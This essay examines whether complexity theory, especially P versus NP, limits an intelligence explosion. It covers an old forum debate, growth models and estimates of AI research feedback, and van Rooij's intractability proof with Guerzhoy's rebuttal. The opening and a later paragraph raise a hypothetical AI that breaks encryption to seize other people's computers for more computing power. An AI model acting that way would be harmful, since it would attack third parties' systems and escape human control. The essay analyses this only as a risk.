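JoshuaZ, the commenter who brought up RSA-129, said most of the probability he gave to an intelligence explosion came from the chance that P = NP in a practical way. An AI with a fast SAT algorithm could break encryption and take over many computers to gain more computing power and data. It could also design better circuits to run on, since circuit design involves NP-complete problems. He said he would be much less worried if someone proved that P ≠ NP, though an earlier discussion had made him less sure that this would be much of a barrier.

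Paul Christiano replied that anyone who thought an explosion was about as likely as P = NP should already feel reassured. JoshuaZ put the chance of P = NP at about 1%. If more than half of his probability of an explosion depended on P = NP, he gave an explosion less than about a 2% chance.

Christiano didn't think an explosion needed P = NP. He considered it beyond debate that some program for modern computers could improve itself explosively, and thought the only question was how likely people were to find one. If a fast SAT algorithm existed, he thought it would let a smart human "go FOOM within a few weeks", without an AI.

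JoshuaZ objected that people can't redesign their own brains. Christiano replied that he meant a person could quickly increase their own power and then dominate human society. He thought JoshuaZ was overlooking that the SAT algorithm's owner could use it to search for a compact program that would help them get more out of the algorithm. JoshuaZ answered that general questions about what programs do are undecidable, and that many uses of the algorithm would work only while its owner kept it secret.

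Undecidability isn't much of an obstacle here, because the search can limit how long each program runs. Suppose the owner wants a faster SAT program of at most 10,000 bits. They could choose 694,000 test formulas, enough by the earlier learning theorem to make failures rare on similar formulas, and search for a program that solves each one within a million steps. If every step adds one variable, the search formula has about 7 × 10¹¹ variables. That is about the number of clauses in the earlier 500-gate circuit problem, so on the same computer an N² algorithm would again take about six days, and an N³ algorithm would take billions of years.

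The owner could then use the new program to search for a better one, but could repeat this only a limited number of times. Any SAT algorithm has to read the formula, which takes at least N steps. Going from N² steps to N would be a billion-fold gain on a formula with a billion variables, but no later algorithm could have a better growth rate. The new program might also be slow on formulas much larger than those it was tested on. To make further gains, the owner would have to use the algorithm to improve other things, such as hardware or AI software.

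The essay's author, rwallace, answered most claims about algorithmic breakthroughs with Amdahl's law, arguing that a new algorithm may speed up only a small part of a larger job. Jordan, a commenter, said that breakthroughs in applied mathematics often solve the main part of a problem. When rwallace answered that every such problem is a small part of some larger one, Jordan accused him of moving the goalposts, since the original problem would still be solved.

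But rwallace accepted that a constructive proof of P = NP would apply to so many problems that it would invalidate his argument against an intelligence explosion. He didn't concede that an explosion would follow, because he thought an AI would still face other difficulties.

The question came up again in 2013, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which framed the problem in economic terms. According to *New report*, the post that announced it, the paper is about the returns on investment in thinking, whether a mind can reinvest them to become smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. A commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, asked for more complexity theory in the discussion. He expected that the faster anyone can solve NP-complete problems, the faster an AI could improve itself.

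### A jump ahead or faster growth

A breakthrough could put an AI ahead by a fixed amount, or it could speed up all later progress. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly distinguishes explosive growth from progress that only speeds up by some multiple and from gains that fade.

Suppose AI software gets twice as good every T years, even after a breakthrough. A k-fold jump equals log₂ k doublings, so it saves T × log₂ k years. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a 100-fold jump would save 3.3 years. The next doubling would still take six months, so progress would stay 3.3 years ahead of schedule without getting any faster.

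For a jump to make later progress faster, the software has to help produce better software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If S is the level of software and R is research effort, the model gives

growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better halves the growth rate.

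Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research, R is proportional to S, and the formula becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

The table shows what a 100-fold jump would do if software had been doubling every six months just before it.

| λ − β | Growth rate just after the jump | Time the jump saves |
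|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as fast | 2.2 years |
| 0 | unchanged | 3.3 years |
| −0.2 | 0.4 times as fast | 5.5 years |

The jump saves the most time in the last row, where the same progress would otherwise have taken longest. In this model the growth rate depends only on S, so a jump just moves the AI to a point it would have reached anyway. With or without the jump, each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

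The chip design example in rwallace's essay fits the middle row. Each generation of computers helps design the next, but the next takes twice as much computing to design, so design time stays the same. He said that sustained faster-than-exponential improvement in any such loop would prove him wrong. Jordan gave an extreme case in which the engineers are digital minds that run 1,000 times faster than people. If Moore's law kept pace with their subjective time, their speed would double in about a day, then in half a day, then in a quarter, and would become infinite in two days. Jordan called this absurd, and it does require that ideas never get harder to find and that factories speed up along with the engineers.

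The formula also assumes that λ and β stay constant, that the jump helps every part of research equally, and that a 100-fold jump uses up as many ideas as 100-fold progress by ordinary research. The last assumption may be wrong for a practical SAT algorithm, because a single idea could make software 100 times better and leave all the other ideas still to be found. In that case, the jump would multiply the growth rate by 100^λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, growth would become about 16 times as fast, instead of 0.4 times as fast. It would still slow down as researchers used up the other ideas, but at each stage it would be about 16 times as fast as without the jump.

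A breakthrough could also change the exponents. A fast search algorithm might make hard ideas easier to find, which would lower β for a while. But it might find most of the good ideas at once, leaving few for later research.

### Naam's model and the replies to it

Ramez Naam thought that new ideas get harder to find too quickly for one breakthrough to set off a runaway series of others. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example: if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

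Naam's figure of 70% follows if a mind of level I can design one of level √I. An AI of level 2 could then design only one of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of its own level. But by the same rule, a team of level 1 could design only an AI of level 1, so it could never have built the level-2 AI.

A follow-up post avoids this problem by starting with an AI of level 1 that can build one of level 2. If difficulty grows as the square of the level, building level 2 has a difficulty of 4. An AI of level 2 can presumably handle twice that difficulty, or 8, so it builds an AI of level √8, or 2.83. The next levels are 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without reaching it. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

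Gwern points out that an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent AI with almost no design work. He also objects that the model fixes the amount of computing for each step. If the AI could get c times as much computing and its copies' work simply added up, the series above would approach 4c instead of 4, so 100 times the computing would raise the limit to 400. The copies' work would probably add up to less than that, but the limit would still rise with more hardware. Naam had acknowledged that the model left out hardware improvements over time.

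Naam's model also assumes that each AI starts its design from nothing. In the Jones model, researchers build on earlier work, so software keeps improving even as progress slows. With λ − β = −0.2 and a first doubling of about six months, software would become roughly 760 times better in ten years. Diminishing returns therefore don't always lead to a ceiling. Even if they did, Gwern argues, an intelligence explosion would still matter if it stopped well above the human level.

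In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely. Since then, researchers have tried to measure the factors that determine whether AI progress would accelerate.

### Estimates of the return to software research

Eth and Davidson explain their approach with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. The model starts with one AI, which writes one paper a month. Whenever the AIs have written enough papers, their software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and one where it needs 1.5 times as many.

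| AIs at work | Papers needed (3 times more each time) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times more each time) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But when each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the number of AIs grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes less time and infinitely many would take only eight months in total. Physical limits would stop the process before then.

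To measure this outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. In the Jones model, r is roughly λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. They report the following estimates from Epoch AI, which are based on past human research.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
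| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the previous one. If the first took a month, the whole series would take less than six months. But the range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and at the low end progress would slow down. Epoch's early analysis suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

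Even a value of r below 1 could allow fast progress for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

These estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, but researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing had grown at the same rate and contributed equally, half of the return would be due to computing. An r of 1.4 would then fall to 0.7 for AI researchers without extra chips. Experiments use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

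How much this matters depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. Writing with Cunningham and others, they call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies could ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Eth and Davidson agree that fixed computing would slow progress, but argue that more efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs.

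### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Most of these calculations assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI now helps its developers enough to produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. In their models, even full automation may not cause this, because ideas get harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

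They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps.

1. The efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and research effort has grown about as fast. Doubling efficiency therefore takes about twice as much research effort as the previous doubling.
2. Doubling efficiency raises the best achievable score by about 4.5 points.
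3. To keep up, those 4.5 points must double the output of AI research, which works out at about 15% more output for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues use AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers to estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to research output since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points raises research output by only about half. If λ is 1 and nothing else grows, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the effect of each point has been increasing.

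The 15% threshold depends heavily on the first step. Some newer estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than a tripling each year, including the sixfold estimate described earlier and a tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite. The table keeps Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research output needed per point |
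|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 7.3% |

With a tenfold gain, the 9% they observed would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain, because it relies partly on people's own reports of how much AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

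The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether one breakthrough would lead to further ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress with how quickly further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether a disease will spread. In its model, AI can progress quickly without amplifying its own progress, for example because companies keep buying more chips. Progress can also become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up.

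Better AI also brings in money for more chips, and the software calculation leaves this money out. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still pay for much of their spending. If better AI led to enough new computing power, progress could accelerate even if the software feedback were too weak to accelerate it alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger economic feedback to be slower than the software feedback. The AI that JoshuaZ imagined would get extra computers sooner, by breaking the encryption on other people's machines.

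A breakthrough that helps with only one part of AI development may cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose the computing needed to train a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing for that process by a factor of 100 would nearly halve the total, but further improvements would save almost nothing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

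A practical SAT algorithm could cause a spurt of this kind. It would speed up chip layout and other work whose results a computer can check quickly, but researchers might still need long training runs to test a new network design at large scale.

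## If P ≠ NP, does that cap what an AI can achieve?

If P ≠ NP, as most experts expect, no AI will find an algorithm that solves every SAT instance in polynomial time. Some writers conclude that even a very intelligent machine could do much less than many people hope or fear.

Naam's argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* rests mainly on chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet chemists still can't calculate exactly how most molecules behave. A water molecule has ten electrons. Describing them on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10³⁰ numbers, and each extra electron multiplies that by 1,000. Approximate methods are faster, but even with the fastest and least accurate, the number of steps grows with about the square of the molecule's size.

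Former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold thinks people who work on hard problems will stay busy, because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, he cites NASA, which employs far more programmers and mathematicians now than it had human "computers" in the 1960s, even though machines have become about a billion times more capable.

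Keith Adams makes the most general claim in Pebblebed's essay on hardness, written partly in 2025 and published in April 2026. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. Hardness is technically defined and applies to every possible algorithm, however clever its inventor. Adams says hard problems also come up often outside cryptography, so he expects them to limit any AI just as they limit people.

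Together, these arguments don't need any single task to be impossible. They need only the cost of doing better to rise so steeply that a much more intelligent agent achieves little more than a less intelligent one. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern sets out the whole argument in eight steps before attacking it:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
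2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have only small consequences.
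8. AIs will therefore have only small consequences in total.

None of the three writers goes quite this far. Naam is mainly arguing against an AI that rapidly improves itself to godlike intelligence, and he says that digital minds at the human level would be "a big deal". Myhrvold is writing about jobs, and Adams about whether the fear of AI justifies extreme measures. But concluding from complexity theory that AI won't matter much requires something like all eight steps. Gwern thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. One false step would break the argument, though that wouldn't show that AIs will have large consequences.

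### Hard problems with easy instances

Gwern's wording of step 2 covers every task "in NP or higher", which includes easy problems such as sorting, because P lies inside NP. The step is plausible only for NP-hard problems, and even for those the theory is about the hardest inputs. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but someone may still solve the instance in front of them or find a way to avoid it.

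Adams gives three examples of hard problems, and people solve large instances of all three. One is to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose there are 1,000 items, the limit is 10,000 grams and every weight is a whole number of grams. A program can find the best value for every limit from 0 to 10,000 grams, first with only one item available, then with two, and so on. For each new item and limit, it compares leaving the item out with packing it and filling the remaining weight in the best way already found. That takes about 10 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The problem is NP-complete only because the weights can be enormous. If they had 100 digits, the program would have to check about 10¹⁰⁰ limits for each item.

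Adams's second example is SAT. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated standard planning problems into formulas. For a problem about satellites, his program solved a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The formula had about 10^6,000,000 possible assignments, but the program never had to undo a choice. Formulas like this have a lot of structure. A satellite can't point at two targets at once, for instance, so setting one variable immediately settles many others. Rintanen calls these sizes extreme and says a more typical formula has fewer than two million variables.

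The third is the travelling-salesman problem. The 85,900 "cities" in the largest exact solution mentioned earlier were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. There are about 10^386,500 possible tours. In 2006 a team that included David Applegate and William Cook used linear programming to prove which was shortest without checking them all.

1. The program gives each link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, which says how much of that link to use. The numbers at each city must add up to 2, since a tour enters and leaves every city once.
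2. It finds the numbers that make the total length as small as possible. Every real tour meets these conditions, so no tour can be shorter than this total.
3. The result usually isn't a tour, because it may split the cities into separate loops or use half a link. The program then adds conditions that every tour meets, such as at least two links leaving every group of cities, and solves the problem again. This raises the minimum length.
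4. If new conditions stop helping, the program picks a link and considers separately the tours that use it and those that don't.
5. When the minimum reaches the length of a tour that someone has already found, that tour must be the shortest.

The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. But this success doesn't carry over to every set of cities. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a 200-city problem that took the best exact program several days, over a million times longer than a typical problem of that size.

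An agent can also change the task. Gwern mentions warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots can track their position without recognising their surroundings. He also lists randomised algorithms, which may give a wrong answer but can be run again. If a test misses an error at most a quarter of the time, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is less than one in a trillion. But Aaronson notes that most theorists expect randomness not to let polynomial-time algorithms solve any more problems, so it probably doesn't help with NP-hard ones.

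### What AlphaFold did and didn't solve

Naam's post lists protein folding among the problems that have stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid. Some of the beads avoid water, and the task is to fold the chain so that as many of those beads as possible touch. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁶ possible folds. In the late 1990s, theorists proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

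Real proteins usually fold in seconds or less, without any special way of solving NP-hard problems. Natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably, so the proteins in living things are a very unusual sample of all possible chains. Some can still settle into the wrong shape, as prions do when they cause disease.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes advantage of this. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, and it compares each new protein with related proteins in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the other. In a 2020 prediction contest, AlphaFold 2 placed the chain's backbone with a typical error of about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large.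 DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

So the NP-hardness of the model was a poor guide to how well a program could predict the shapes of natural proteins. But AlphaFold didn't solve the NP-hard problem. Its predictions are much less reliable for an arbitrary chain with no known relatives, and it can't prove that any shape has the lowest energy. It predicts a likely final shape, but not how the protein reaches it. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and some parts have no fixed shape. In AlphaFold's first predictions for the whole set of human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had positions rated confident. A predicted structure also doesn't establish whether a drug that fits it will be safe.

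Naam was therefore right that exact chemistry is intractable, but wrong if he meant that useful predictions had to wait for exact chemistry.

### Approximations, random problems and chaos

Gwern relies heavily on approximate answers, but some of those are NP-hard to find too. The main result is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the early 1990s. It shows how to rewrite an ordinary proof for an NP problem so that a checker has to read only a few randomly chosen bits. If the answer to the problem is "yes", some proof passes every possible check, and if the answer is "no", every supposed proof fails at least half of them.

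Each check is a condition on a few bits, and there are only polynomially many checks. Suppose a fast algorithm could always find bits that met more than half of the maximum number of conditions that can be met together. If the answer to the original NP problem were "yes", the algorithm would meet more than half of the checks, which is impossible if the answer is "no", so it would solve the problem. Finding such an approximation is therefore as hard as finding the exact answer. The seven-eighths limit for SAT in section one comes from a stronger version of this theorem, and the Unique Games Conjecture implies more such limits.

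How closely an AI can approximate the best answer depends heavily on the problem. Finding the largest clique, a group whose members are all linked to one another, is one of the hardest problems to approximate. Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that, for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to tell networks of n people with a clique of n^(1−ε) members from networks whose largest clique has only n^ε. For a million people and ε = 0.1, those sizes would be about 250,000 and 4. By contrast, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour of cities on a flat map.

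These results are still about worst cases, and programs often find the largest clique in real social networks quickly because most people know few of the others. But some problems also seem hard on typical inputs. Suppose each clause of a formula contains three variables chosen at random. With far fewer than 4.27 clauses per variable, almost every formula has a solution, and programs usually find one quickly. With far more, almost none does, and a contradiction gets easier to find. Close to 4.27, a formula with about a thousand variables can be too hard for the kind of program that solved Rintanen's formula with 20 million, because random formulas lack the structure that made his easy. Cryptographers deliberately create problems that are hard on typical inputs, and their work is the best evidence that such problems exist.

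Aaronson adds that people may overestimate shortcuts because they never attempt searches that look hopeless. His examples from 2017 are brute-force searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis up to a billion lines long and for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. But both examples assume brute force, and Gwern points out that practical problems can usually be solved in more than one way.

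Chaos is a different kind of limit, because it would remain even if P = NP. Suppose each collision on a billiard table makes an error in a ball's position ten times larger. A person who judges the starting position to within a millimetre would be out by 10 centimetres, more than the width of a ball, after two collisions. An AI that measured it ten million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would be just as far out after nine, so the extra precision would let it predict only seven more collisions.

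Gwern answers that an agent may be able to control what it can't predict, an idea he takes from the mathematician John von Neumann. A billiards player does this by planning one shot, seeing where the balls stop and then planning the next, so errors don't build up over a whole game. This works only if the agent can act often enough and strongly enough. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, and people still can't steer storms more than 70 years later.

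### From small advantages to large effects

Step 3 doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. The base of the exponential depends on the method, so two agents that both face exponential growth can still differ greatly in the size of the problems they can solve. The table shows the largest problem each of four hypothetical methods could solve in 10¹⁸ steps, which take about one second on a leading supercomputer, and the largest each could solve in the same time on a machine a million times faster.

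| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | With a million times more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 60 | 80 |
| 1.31ⁿ | 153 | 205 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 435 | 580 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 4,165 | 5,554 |

An agent that knew only the method in the first row would gain just 20 units of problem size from the faster machine. An agent with the method in the last row could handle problems about 70 times larger on the slower machine. Whether a better method exists depends on the problem, and P ≠ NP doesn't settle that.

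A commenter under *10 quick takes about AGI* suspected that intelligence must ultimately work by trying possibilities, as evolution does. The post's author replied that people design engines and computer chips, which evolution never produced in billions of years of trial and error. Chip designers solve NP-hard layout problems only approximately, but well enough to make working chips.

Step 4 fails wherever small differences decide who wins or how much profit remains. Gwern's examples include races won by a fraction of a second and delivery companies with profits of only a few per cent of revenue. A delivery company that takes in $100 and spends $96 makes a profit of $4. If better route planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by 24%. The step does hold for some tasks, such as weather forecasting, where the earlier estimate was that 1,000 times more computing would cut the error of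 a three-day forecast by only about a third.

Step 5 ignores how advantages build up over many decisions. If a plan has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong succeeds 37% of the time, while one that gets 0.1% wrong succeeds 90% of the time. Gwern makes a similar calculation for chess. In 2016 the program Komodo was rated 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had peaked at 2,882. Those ratings give Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game against Carlsen. If there were no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

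Step 7 doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, but anyone with the files and enough hardware can copy AlphaZero. Hertling agreed with Naam that an AI wouldn't become superhuman overnight, but thought the sheer number of AIs could change the world. He imagined an AI that needed 10,000 computers. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the same AI would need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Chips no longer improve that reliably, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. A million copies of an ordinary engineer would greatly affect the economy even if none of them solved a harder problem than people already can.

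### A limit that people share

Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP implies nothing about the difference between human brains and computers, because it would limit both. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every NP problem quickly, since they would only need to be smarter than people and have better rules of thumb.

The theoretical difficulty of a task and the gap between people and machines can vary independently, as four examples show.

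| Task | What makes it easy or hard | Gap between the best people and the best machines |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | very few positions | none, since both can play perfectly |
| Adding long columns of numbers | a fast algorithm exists | machines are billions of times faster |
| Go | difficulty grows very steeply with the size of the board | machines win easily, though they don't play perfectly |
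| Predicting a fair lottery | nobody has the necessary data | none, since both can only guess |

A shared limit would keep AI close to people only if people were already near it. On some tasks they are. People who draw a route by eye through a few dozen points often come within about 10% of the shortest tour, so no AI could save them much distance. Go players weren't near the limit, although nobody could be sure of that until programs beat them. Gwern notes that Myhrvold chose chess and Go as his examples of impressive AI. Both games are hard in the way that Myhrvold expected would protect mathematicians' work. Hard problems guarantee that there will always be more work to do, but machines may still do it better than people.

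Gwern also compares cats with people. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, 113 times as many. He thinks each additional neuron probably added less than the one before, and the same laws of computation apply to both species, yet people have remade most of the planet. Naam points out that Intel, which he treats as a superhuman intelligence, has improved its chips steadily, without runaway growth. But Intel's tens of thousands of people, using powerful computers, can design chips that no single engineer could, even though P ≠ NP would limit both.

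The best criticism of Gwern's essay came in an online discussion from a complexity theorist who writes as lazygraduatestudent. The theorist accepted most of Gwern's points about worst cases and constant factors, but argued that many problems are hard in practice and that complexity theory helps to explain why. One example is working out who would win a game of Go, and by how much, if both sides played perfectly from a random position. Even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not finish before the universe ended. But an AI doesn't need the answer to beat every human player, so lazygraduatestudent concluded that such limits don't make AI harmless.

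Gwern replied that random Go positions don't come up naturally, and that even if humans can't do hard tasks either, this is compatible with Naam's conclusion that everyone is equally powerful. Go answers the second objection, since programs and people face the same hard game and the programs win. His first objection is weaker, because nobody knows what share of the problems that matter in practice resemble random Go positions, and the examples of proteins, cliques and random formulas give conflicting evidence.

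Both agree that no AI could do everything. The case for this is very strong and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because some problems are uncomputable, others provably take exponential time, and chaos and missing data limit forecasts. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram answers "firmly no" to whether AI could solve every scientific question, though he expects it to help with many. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* gives similar theorems, including the NP-completeness of SAT, as grounds for doubt about AI in mathematics. So Adams is right to object when people assume that a superintelligence could compute anything. For example, an AI probably couldn't predict exactly how every government would respond to its plans.

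The claim that no AI could far exceed people needs a different argument, and lazygraduatestudent offers a limited version. People can follow any step-by-step procedure, so with enough time, pencils and paper they could work through whatever an AI does, which might make the AI more like a very fast human than a god. Gwern objects that a notepad can't replace another hundred billion neurons, and that someone who follows a chess program's instructions by hand is only running the program slowly. If the person were a million times slower than the AI, checking one minute of its thinking would take almost two years.

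## Is building a human-level AI itself an intractable problem?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that finding the right program for a human-level AI could take more computing than anyone will ever have. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could do it in principle. But they say they have proved that nobody can produce such a system in practice by training it on data.

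### The learning problem and the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program A, at most K bits long, that behaves at least slightly like a person:

Pr[A(s) is something a person might do in situation s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

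Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s, so random guessing scores |B_s|/|B|. Each situation is n bits long. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If n is 1,000 and d is 2, beating chance by one in a million is enough. The method may also fail on most attempts.

The theorem states that no polynomial-time method can meet even this low standard. Its proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer can draw random examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two cases holds:

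1. Some efficient program of at most k bits gives the right label every time.
2. No program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin toss.

In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable if no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-complete problems.

Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. A computer could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, run the method many times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If any program beat a coin toss, the first case would hold. If none did, the second would. For example, suppose one run in 100 produces a program that is right 51% of the time. After 500 runs, the chance that none has succeeded is below 1%, and 400,000 new examples per program are enough to tell 51% from 50%. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly,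 which contradicts Hirahara's theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it, such as language. They call such systems "decoys", however impressive they look. They also argue that engineers couldn't solve the problem by building the parts separately, because a fast way to make and combine the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

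### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is about the wrong data. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, so the proof shows that every efficient learning method fails on some such distribution. It doesn't show that any of them fails on human behaviour, which is one particular, highly structured distribution. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

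Calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete would be the same mistake, since the formula might be one of the easy ones with two variables in each clause.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would work just as well for tasks that computers have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs that neural networks learned to label in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

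Some distributions are too hard to learn. For example, the labels could come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next output. But nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar.

One possible defence is that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper, as van Rooij and colleagues note, so human behaviour might include examples of every kind of computation. Guerzhoy replies that people usually write down the intermediate steps, and learning from those steps may be much easier than learning from the final answers. Data that left the steps out could make the problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, if someone enciphers messages with a secret key, neither an AI nor another person can predict the result from past messages.

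Van Rooij and colleagues also stress that they consider only distributions that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows huge numbers of distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest haven't changed their conclusion. Their 2026 article on psychology and AI again calls AI systems decoys and cites the 2024 paper as support.

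I think Guerzhoy is right about the central flaw. The prediction about the next few decades also doesn't follow, because a theorem about how difficulty grows can't provide a date. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. To repair the proof, someone would first need to define "human-like" mathematically, then show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit human behaviour, as the networks that learned ImageNet had assumptions that suit photographs.

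The proof also depends on the size limit. If Ingenia's method could return a program much longer than k bits, the test would no longer work, because a longer program might beat a coin toss even in the second case. Van Rooij and colleagues say that an engineer who buys more memory just gets a larger K. But the theorem would then be about different data, for which even the larger program was only just big enough.

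### Why large networks are easier to train

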